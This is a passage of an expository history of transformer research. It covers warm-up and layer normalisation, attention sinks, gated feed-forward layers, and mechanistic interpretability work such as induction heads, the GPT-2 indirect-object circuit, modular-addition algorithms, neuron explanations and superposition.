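The 2017 team raised the learning rate gradually over the first 4,000 steps, a practice called warm-up, and applied layer normalisation after adding each attention or feed-forward layer's output to the residual stream. They gave no reason for either choice. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020), Xiong, Yang and colleagues argued that this placement of normalisation makes warm-up necessary.

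"On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture" first reports that removing warm-up from the training of a small German-to-English model lowered its score from about 34 BLEU to 8.45. With a short warm-up of 500 steps, the model scored 31.16 at one maximum learning rate and 2.77 at double that rate. Other researchers had suggested that warm-up helps because Adam, the usual training algorithm, adapts the size of its updates to past ones and has too few of these at the start. Plain gradient descent does not adapt in this way, but the model trained with it still scored barely above zero without warm-up, so Adam cannot be the whole reason.

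Xiong and colleagues compared two ways of arranging a layer, where f stands for attention or the feed-forward step:

2017 arrangement (Post-LN): new x = LayerNorm(x + f(x))

Later arrangement (Pre-LN): new x = x + f(LayerNorm(x))

They calculated the gradients in the last layer of an untrained network. A gradient measures how much the error changes when a weight changes slightly, and plain gradient descent adjusts each weight in proportion to it. Passing a gradient back through layer normalisation divides it by roughly the length of the input vector. In the 2017 arrangement, every normalisation resets this length, so the gradients in the last layer are equally large at any network depth. With Pre-LN, the layers' outputs accumulate, and the squared length of the vector grows in proportion to the number of layers, L. The final normalisation then shrinks the gradients by a factor of about √L,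 or 3.5 for 12 layers.

On this account, large updates near the output destabilise a 2017-style network early in training, and warm-up keeps the updates small until the gradients have fallen. Xiong and colleagues measured gradients in real networks and found the pattern they had calculated. A fixed, very small learning rate also prevented most of the damage, although training was much slower. Their theory implied that a Pre-LN model might not need warm-up. Trained without it, a Pre-LN model still scored about 34 BLEU, and it took only 9 passes through the data to do about as well as the 2017 arrangement did in 15.

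The calculation simplifies the network to one head per layer, with equal attention to every word, and covers only the moment before training starts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, disputed that uneven gradients were the root cause. They found that gradients faded as they passed back through the network only in 2017-style decoders. Combining a 2017-style encoder with a Pre-LN decoder, each 18 layers deep, removed the fading, but training still failed. They also showed that Adam largely evens out the updates when the gradients are uneven.

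Liu and colleagues blamed amplification instead. In the 2017 arrangement, the state after each layer depends heavily on what that layer just added, so small changes to the weights throughout the network combine into a large change in the output. They estimated that this change grows in proportion to the number of layers, N, in the 2017 arrangement, but only in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N with Pre-LN. Going from 6 layers to 18 would triple it in the 2017 arrangement but raise it by about 43% with Pre-LN.

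This formula accounted for 99% of the variation in how much the output changed under random weight changes, and 75% under real Adam updates. The paper offers the last step, from large output changes to failed training, as a conjecture. The hybrid experiment is good evidence against fading gradients as the cause, but it doesn't rule out that large gradients near the output contribute.

Their theory also offers an explanation for why Pre-LN can produce worse models. Across 15 combinations of training settings, Pre-LN always trained successfully, while the 2017 arrangement failed 7 times but produced the better model in 7 of the 8 cases where it succeeded. Liu and colleagues thought that the upper layers of a Pre-LN network add too little to the state to make full use of the depth. They changed the starting weights so that layers depended less on their own outputs early in training, and could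 then train a 2017-style translation model with 72 layers. *GradInit* (2021) reports that well-chosen starting weights let the original design train without warm-up. Warm-up therefore seems to be one of several ways to compensate for a poor starting point.

Most developers took the simpler route and moved the normalisation. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Fedus, Narang and colleagues, 2021) reports that all current implementations had done so by 2021.

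### Attention with nothing useful to read

An attention head's weights add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when it has nothing useful to copy. The 2017 paper does not discuss this case. When it arises in large language models, many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across the problem while trying to save memory. When Llama-2-13B, a model from Meta, kept the keys and values of only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next token) rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 instead gave a perplexity of 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly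 mattered.

Softmax explains why losing a meaningless token does so much damage. Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 5 and ten other tokens a score of 0. The first token gets about 94% of the attention, and each of the others gets about 0.6%. If the first token disappears, each of the others gets 10%, about 16 times as much as before. The head, which had been adding almost nothing, now adds a mixture of ten irrelevant values. Xiao and colleagues thought that models use the first token to absorb unneeded attention because every later position can attend to it.

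They trained three small models to test the idea. One had an extra trainable token at the start of every text, and that token alone kept it stable when older text was dropped. Another had a modified softmax with 1 added to the denominator, which lets a head's attention weights add up to less than 1. This model should not have needed a sink if the sum were the whole explanation, but its perplexity was 29,214 without the first tokens and 19.90 with just one of them. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports a more decisive result from a larger change, replacing softmax with a function that scores each token separately. No sinks appeared in models of up to a billion weights.

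In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that this behaviour helps keep the vectors at different positions distinct. Every attention layer mixes information between positions, and after many rounds of averaging the vectors can become too similar to tell apart. A head can avoid adding to this mixing by attending to the first token. The researchers examined a first-layer head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the marker that begins the text. The marker's value vector was the shortest of those they plotted, so attending to it added very little to the residual stream.

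They then changed one word in a prompt to Gemma, such as "greatest" to "best", and recorded how far the effect spread. It spread much more when they removed the starting marker. This fits their explanation, but removing a marker that the model has always relied on may disturb it in other ways. In small models trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first, and predicted about as well as the other models did with the marker in place.

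If sinks limit mixing, they should be more common in models that mix more. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on texts of different lengths and found almost no sinks in those trained on 128-token texts and many more in those trained on longer texts. They also measured the share of heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average. It was 46% in the model with 8 billion weights, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion.

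Barbero and colleagues call sinks necessary for handling long texts. Results from the models without softmax suggest a weaker conclusion, that heads need some way to do nothing and a sink is a convenient way when attention weights must add up to 1. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, still describes this requirement as a "widely discussed explanation" and also reports sinks in models that process images. Because of sinks, a thick line to a token in a drawing of attention may show a head that is contributing almost nothing.

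### Neurons that multiply

Vaswani and colleagues gave no reason for the shape of their neurons, which replace negative values with zero (a function called ReLU). In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the 2017 authors, tried several alternatives. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, got the best results from gated layers such as

FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

Here Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth curve similar to ReLU, and ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron has two sets of incoming weights, one in W and one in V, and its activation is the product of two numbers, one from each set. Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third so that every model had the same number of weights.

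Fedus and colleagues, including Shazeer, repeated the test a year later while comparing dozens of proposed changes to the transformer. The table gives each model's error in filling in missing text (log-perplexity, where lower is better).

| Feed-forward neurons | 2020 test | 2021 test |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, as in 2017 | 1.677 | 1.838 |
| GELU (a smooth curve) | 1.679 | 1.838 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.847 |
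| Gated, no curve | 1.648 | 1.798 |
| Gated with ReLU | 1.645 | 1.803 |
| Gated with GELU | 1.633 | 1.792 |
| Gated with Swish | 1.636 | 1.789 |

Changing the curve alone made almost no difference, while multiplying helped even without a curve. The gain is small but probably real. In shorter runs that Shazeer repeated four times, the best gated layers were ahead by about 0.05, while results for the same design typically varied by 0.01 or less. Shazeer did not try to explain why the gated layers worked, writing "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

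Most of the other changes in the 2021 comparison did not help, even though the papers that introduced them had reported improvements. Fedus and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the versions used in the comparison, and the six who replied found no mistakes. Fedus and colleagues concluded that many improvements may work only with the software and tasks they were developed with. This could apply to gating too, since both tests used closely related software and tasks. But gating also raised the translation score, from 26.62 to 27.02 BLEU with Swish, and developers of open language models have since adopted it widely.

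In May 2026, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, offered an explanation. They studied a table K, called the neural tangent kernel, which records for every pair of training examples how similarly the two would change the weights. In a simple two-layer network, gating multiplies each entry by the similarity of the inputs:

new Kᵢⱼ ≈ Kᵢⱼ × (xᵢ · xⱼ) / d

For random inputs with 512 entries, the multiplier is about 1 when an example is paired with itself and typically about 0.04 in size when paired with another. Training on one example therefore interferes less with the others.

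This affects training speed because the training error splits into components. Each step multiplies a component by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is a number (an eigenvalue) that depends on K. The largest λ limits how high η can safely be, and the smallest determines how long the slowest component takes to shrink. If the largest is 10, the smallest is 0.1 and η is 0.1, the slowest component shrinks by 1% per step and takes 69 steps to halve. If gating lowers the largest to 2, η can be 0.5, and halving takes 14 steps. Lyu and colleagues proved that for random inputs the ratio of largest to smallest grows as n/d without gating and n/d² with it, where n is the number of examples.

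Their theory also implies that, at low learning rates, an ungated network learns faster at first and a gated one overtakes it later. They saw this in small networks trained on random data and on images of handwritten digits. In GPT-2 and an image transformer, gating lowered the ratio as expected.

The proof assumes two layers, random inputs and a network so wide that its weights barely move during training. Yang and colleagues had argued in 2022 that such a regime is unsuitable for training large language models because the network learns no new features. The measurements on GPT-2 suggest that the explanation holds at least in part for full transformers, but nobody has proved this.

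Lyu and colleagues also checked whether gated models do better on new data than their training error would suggest. They compared models with and without gating that had the same training error, including versions of GPT-2, and found no clear difference in how much worse the models did on new text. Gating seems to help a transformer fit its training data faster, but this doesn't explain why what the transformer learns also works on new text.

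## 2021 to 2025: Reading algorithms out of small transformers

By 2021 researchers could often find information in a transformer, such as a sentence's grammatical tree in BERT's vectors, but they could not list the steps by which the model built or used the tree. Some researchers, many of them at Anthropic, now tried to find those steps. They compared the task to reconstructing a program's readable source code from its machine code.

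Earlier work had a similar aim. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers in the 1990s extracted simple rule-following machines from recurrent networks. In 2020 a project on image networks looked for circuits, sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable task. Transformers needed different methods because they have attention heads, which have no equivalent in those image networks.

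### Writing a transformer as a sum of paths

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) started with very small models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. These models had at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, and the layers contained only attention. The researchers left out feed-forward layers because they had made much less progress in understanding them.

A model with no layers looks up the current token's embedding and turns it straight into scores for the next token. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it can't use any earlier word. With one attention layer, the scores at position i are

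W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (W_U Wʰ W_E) tⱼ

Here tⱼ is the token at position j, W_E is the table of embeddings, and W_U is the matrix that produces the final scores. Aʰᵢⱼ is the attention weight that head h gives to position j, and Wʰ combines the two matrices that turn the vector at that position into the head's output. The first term is a path that bypasses the attention layer. Every other term is a path from one token, through one head, to the scores. All of these paths start at input tokens, so they can't be traced back any further.

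Each head's contribution also separates into two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The table W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that make queries and keys, gives the attention score between any two tokens and so determines where the head reads. The table W_U Wʰ W_E gives the effect of each token on the score of every possible next token, or what the head writes. The entries in these tables have a definite meaning, unlike the entries of a query, because rotating the queries and keys together leaves the tables unchanged.

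Elhage and colleagues searched the tables of one-layer models for large entries and found three-word patterns. After "Israel" and a later "K", for instance, a head raised the score of "nes", as in Knesset, the Israeli parliament. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, meaning attending to a word made that word more likely to come next.

The tables also explained some odd mistakes. Suppose a head raises the scores of "in mind" and "at bay" after "keep". It does this by attending from both "in" and "at" to "keep", and by writing "mind" and "bay" whenever it attends to "keep". It must then also raise the scores of "in bay" and "at mind", because what it writes depends only on the word it reads from. The researchers often found such errors.

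In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use what heads in the first layer have written. If each layer has 12 heads, the output is a sum over one path that bypasses both layers, 24 that go through a single head and 144 that go through two heads in a row. In the model that Elhage and colleagues examined, the two-head paths hardly affected the predictions, but first-layer heads still mattered because they changed where second-layer heads attended.

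### Induction heads

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" near the start and has just reached "Mrs" again, and treat each word as one token. A pair of heads can predict "Dursley" in three steps:

1. At "Dursley", a first-layer head attends to the previous word and adds a vector to the residual stream that encodes "the word before this was Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", a second-layer head makes a query that encodes "Mrs". It makes its keys from the information that the first head wrote, so the key at "Dursley" also encodes "Mrs", and the two match.
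3. The second head copies from "Dursley" and raises the score of "Dursley" as the next word.

Elhage and colleagues named the second head an induction head. It completes any sequence of the form "A B … A" with "B". They confirmed this by repeating a sequence of random tokens, whose order the model could not have learned in training, and the heads attended to the right places. A one-layer model of this kind can't do the same, because its key at "Dursley" depends only on that word and its position.

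In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, even in large models. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens.

They followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, the difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads appeared in the same period. One-layer models showed no such jump and didn't develop induction heads.

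The researchers also compared one model's predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after this change. The model became much better at predicting the end of "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley". Both effects would be expected from induction heads.

Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together because something else causes both, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They let each head blend the key at a position with the key at the position before it, which removes the need for the first of the two heads. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. The researchers also removed heads one at a time from trained models. Induction heads accounted for almost all the in-context learning in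 small models without feed-forward layers. Removing them also reduced in-context learning in small models with feed-forward layers, but the researchers thought this only suggested that induction heads were the main cause.

The researchers did not remove heads from their full-size models, and for some of these they had only 15 snapshots of training. They acknowledged that when induction heads form, the models might be learning to combine layers in general, which would produce other useful mechanisms at the same time. In a model with 13 billion weights, they found induction heads that did more than copy. One attended from a sentence to the matching words of its translation. Another helped to sort pairs such as "blue pear" and "July bird" into four categories, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. These heads make the wider claim plausible, but a few chosen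 cases can't show how much of a model's learning depends on induction heads.

Later experiments filled some of the gaps. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that in a small network trained on a labelling task, a sudden fall in error also coincided with the appearance of induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that removed every induction head from three language models and then tested how well they predicted artificial sequences of tokens. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. It also fell sharply in the model with 3 billion, but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other, randomly chosen heads did little harm. However, the artificial sequences contained repeated patterns, which is where induction heads should help most.

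Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the idea on prompts that contain solved examples of a task. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples illustrate. Removing the function vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing the induction heads, especially in larger models. Many function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Olsson and colleagues had measured how well models predict ordinary text, which is a broader ability, so the two results don't directly conflict. But the original proposal now looks doubtful for learning a task from a few examples, the ability that made GPT-3 famous.

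### How GPT-2 picks the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) moved from tiny models to GPT-2 small, which OpenAI had released for general use. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a feed-forward layer. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule gives the answer: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and write the other.

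The researchers made test sentences from 15 templates. The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of about 80%, presumably because it counted an answer as right only if it was the model's first choice among all tokens.

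To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from a different prompt. The second prompt had the same structure but three unrelated names, so it gave no reason to prefer Mary or John. The effect of a head is then

effect = gap in the original run − gap with the head's output replaced

A large positive effect means the head carried information the model needed. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to locate facts, does the reverse by restoring a correct state.

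If a head's output changes, every later head that uses it may change too. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which sends the replaced output only to a chosen destination, such as the final scores or another head's queries. They first found the heads that directly affected the final scores, then worked backward through the network, finding the heads that affected those already found. They identified 26 heads in seven classes.

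| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | At "went", record that the word before was "John" |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to "went" and pass on where "John" first occurred |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and pass on its position |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
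| Name movers | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the right name if the name movers are missing |

The researchers tested many of these descriptions separately. The three name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. To check whether they copied names in general, the researchers passed each head the state at a name and looked at which words its output favoured most. The same name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

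The S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John" and, to a lesser extent, the name itself. When Wang and colleagues altered the position information coming from the induction and duplicate-token heads, the gap fell nearly as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name while keeping its position made little difference. Induction heads usually help copy a word, but here they help locate one, and the researchers did not work out how.

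Then they removed all three name movers at once, expecting the model to fail. The gap shrank by only 5%, because eight other heads took over the copying. The researchers suggested that this came from dropout, which trains a network to work with some of its parts missing. A head can matter even if removing it changes little, as in the translation models that Michel and colleagues studied.

### Scoring a circuit

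Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by replacing the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. The gap was 87% of its normal size, and they called this percentage the circuit's faithfulness. But a smaller version without the backup and negative heads scored about as high, so a high score doesn't mean that a circuit is complete.

For a stricter test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contained everything that mattered, performance should have dropped equally in both. The drops were roughly equal when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the set that would make the two differ most, they found a difference of 3.09, which is 87% of the original gap, so the model must have had other ways of finding the name. The sets of heads found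 by this search usually had no obvious meaning.

The circuit helped the researchers predict a mistake. If the model rules out "John" because the name occurs twice, repeating "Mary" too should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

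Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much the 87% depends on the method used to remove parts of the model. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. Researchers can remove a whole head or only its connections to particular other heads. They can replace its output with zero, an average or the output from another prompt, at every word or only at some.

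Miller and colleagues tried several combinations on the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads at particular words, so the test closest to their account removes all the other connections at those words. In that test, the typical score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Other combinations gave much lower scores, and some results were negative.

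The score also depends on whether the gaps are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 2. Adding up the gaps before dividing gives 5/5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) / 2, or 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first, which gave lower scores. Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit matched the model on average but often differed greatly from it on single sentences, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

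They traced part of the problem to the definition of the task. If researchers replace everything outside the circuit with averages from similar sentences, those averages still carry the information that a name should come next, and the circuit only has to select the right one. If they replace it with zeros, the circuit must also supply that information. Miller and colleagues confirmed this with tiny transformers whose weights were generated by a program to carry out a known algorithm. In one of these, a connection carried only the positions of words, which are the same in every prompt. The connection was therefore essential when the researchers replaced its signal with zero, but irrelevant when they used the signal from another prompt.

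Researchers have since developed automated searches for circuits. One early method, ACDC, removes connections one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output. A faster method estimates the effects of all connections from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. Both can save months of manual work, but the circuit they find depends on the kind of replacement they use. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to account for.

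Miller and colleagues' criticism weakens the claim that the 26 heads amount to 87% of the mechanism. It weakens the claims about individual heads' roles much less, since the evidence that name movers attend to names and copy them comes from other tests. The account also has a gap that a different score would not fill, because Wang and colleagues left the feed-forward layers in place throughout and did not investigate what those layers contribute. The model could not do the task when all the feed-forward layers after the first were removed.

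### Adding numbers on a circle

The most complete account of a trained transformer is of a network that performs a single task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network had four attention heads, 512 neurons and about 227,000 weights, calculated from the published sizes. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

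The network first memorised its training examples and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it quite suddenly began to answer nearly all the others correctly. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. It meant the network had found a general method, which Nanda and colleagues identified.

The network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, as one does on a clock. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network's embeddings supply the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (0.5, −0.866) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the sum:

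cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, or one o'clock, which is right because 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score:

cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c

For 1 o'clock the score is 0.866 × 0.866 + 0.5 × 0.5, which is 1, the highest possible. For 2 o'clock it is 0.866, and for 7 o'clock, on the opposite side, it is −1.

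With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3° apart, so the second-best score would be 0.998. The network avoids such near ties by using five circles at once, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart instead of one. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, for a total of 5 if all the circles count equally. A number one higher or lower is far from it on most of the circles, so its total is about −2.

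Nanda and colleagues first noticed the pattern when they plotted the embeddings and activations, which rose and fell in regular waves. They then looked for the identities in the weights. The matrix that connects the neurons to the final scores could be approximated by sines and cosines at the five frequencies with an error of less than 0.55%. When they combined the neurons' activations as this matrix does, cos(a + b) and sin(a + b) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the results.

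They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with formulas, each using waves of a single frequency. This raised the prediction error, which was already tiny, by only 3% and caused no wrong answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores made the predictions much worse. Removing everything else lowered the error by 70%, so the parts that the theory left out were mostly noise. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for GPT-2's circuit, where the unexplained parts contributed to the answers.

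Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. It began to form after about 1,400 passes and developed steadily until about 9,400, but the test results did not show this progress because the network still failed on new questions. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues could not have predicted when the improvement would come, and their measure works only for this task.

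Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks can learn different algorithms for this kind of addition. They used remainders after division by 59. An ordinary one-layer transformer learned the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which they named the Clock. When they made the attention constant, so that both numbers always counted equally, the network learned another method, the Pizza.

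The Pizza method also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. All pairs whose sums have the same remainder have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line. On the 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 have the midpoint (0.25, 0.07), while 6 and 7, which also add up to 1 o'clock, have (−0.93, −0.25). Both points lie on the line at 15°, but the first is 0.26 from the centre and the second 0.97. The network's output should therefore favour the right answer much more strongly for 6 + 7 than for 10 + 3. With the Clock method, the distance between the numbers should make no difference.

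The constant-attention network's scores followed the Pizza pattern. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for 75%. The Pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre, so the network needs several circles that fail on different pairs. It answered 33% of questions correctly with one circle and 91% with three.

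Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the attention was constant. As normal attention increased, networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, with wider networks switching at higher levels. Many networks used neither method. Of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles, and with two to four layers, only 6% to 12% did. The others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those algorithms for later work.

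These results show that two networks can give the same answers to every question by different methods. Researchers who have worked out one network's algorithm therefore need to check whether the next network uses it too, even if the task and the training data are the same. Many of these networks had unusual attention, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary transformers. The results don't cast doubt on what Nanda and colleagues found in their own network, which they also saw with other starting weights and divisors.

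### What this settles about opacity

These results refute the strongest version of the claim that transformers are black boxes, namely that their design makes it impossible to understand what their weights do. In the addition network, researchers can write down the learned procedure in a few lines, point to the weights that carry out each step and predict what will happen if they remove those weights.

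Whether even very small models are understood depends on what one means by understanding. Elhage and colleagues wrote that there was no longer "any algorithmic mystery" in a one-layer model without feed-forward layers. But the model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each of its tables has about 2.5 billion entries. They compared understanding the model to understanding a large database, where one can look up any entry and know what it means, but nobody can hold all the entries in their head.

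The other difficulty is size. GPT-3 has roughly 770,000 times as many weights as the addition network, and nobody can list all the questions people might ask it. The work on GPT-2 small explains only how the model chooses between two names in sentences built from 15 templates. In a first look at the next larger version of GPT-2, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that directly affected the answer, but some of these did not attend to either name.

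Elhage and colleagues studied models without feed-forward layers, which hold most of a typical language model's weights, and Wang and colleagues left these layers unexplained in their circuit. Nanda and colleagues could explain most of the neurons in their model because each one worked at a single frequency. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they fire on several apparently unrelated inputs, so researchers could not extend the method directly. By 2025 Anthropic had traced parts of the computation in one of its commercial models, but it still opened the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the web page that lists this research, by writing of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

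## 2022 to 2025: The attempt to separate overlapping concepts

In a one-layer language model that Anthropic trained for research, a single neuron fired on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and web browsers' requests to servers. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) uses it as an example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated kinds of input. The neuron's firing alone therefore doesn't show which kind of text the model was processing. Geva and colleagues had looked only at the texts that activated each neuron most. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning in such texts.

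### Asking GPT-4 to describe every neuron

The largest version of GPT-2 has 307,200 neurons, far too many for people to examine one by one. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to examine them in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 short excerpts through GPT-2 and showed GPT-4 the five that activated a neuron most strongly. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to, then used only that description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of other excerpts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the description was no help.

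OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the "vast majority" of descriptions scored poorly. When Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on 480 neurons picked at random, the average score was 0.12. (They used a weaker model, GPT-3.5, to make the predictions, so OpenAI's own average may differ.)

A low score can mean that a neuron has no simple meaning or that GPT-4 described it badly. OpenAI acknowledged that people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, and that some neurons might stand for concepts nobody has a word for.

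High scores were unreliable too. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, counted about 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, or 0.6% of the total, and checked 300 of them. The neurons fired on only 64% of the test phrases that matched their descriptions, and only half of the phrases that made them fire were matches. One neuron, described as firing on days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

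Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong description can score well. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but GPT-4 describes it as responding to the years 2000 and 2001. The scoring used five excerpts that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. If 1% of all excerpts contain "2001", there is about a 5% chance that at least one of the random ones will contain it and reveal the mistake.

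They also used activation patching to test whether GPT-2 used the neurons as described, for example whether changing a neuron said to represent years would change the year in the answer. They found no evidence that GPT-2 used the neurons this way, and suggested that the important structure was probably spread over many neurons.

### Five features in two dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, single neurons are hard to interpret because a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that represents one concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this happens in very small networks.

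They trained a network to compress five numbers into two and then recover the five. Each number represented how strongly one feature was present, and the training error gave some features more importance than others. The formula was

x′ = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W turns the five numbers in x into two, which gives each feature a direction in a plane. Wᵀ, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, turns the two numbers back into five, and b is a list of trained constants.

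When all five features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon the directions are 72° apart. Suppose only the feature at 0° is present, with a strength of 1. To read a feature, the network measures how far the stored point lies along that feature's direction. This gives 1 for the feature that is present, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two on the far side. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and replaces negative results with zero, only the feature at 0° is left. Its value is now 0.69 instead of 1, but making the feature vectors slightly longer would correct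 that.

The method can fail when two features are present at once. If the features at 0° and 144° are both present, each reads only 0.19, because they pull the stored point in different directions. The absent feature between them, at 72°, reads 0.62. After the subtraction, the output shows only the absent feature.

Overlap is therefore worthwhile only if features rarely occur together. If each of the five is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide 8% of the time, but only 0.1% of the time if each is present 1% of the time. Concepts in language are often this rare; most tokens, for instance, do not refer to Martin Luther King. Large networks also have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

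Elhage and colleagues chose the features in this experiment and made them rare, and they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because Bricken and colleagues also found them in models where only one neuron could fire at a time and features therefore could not overlap.

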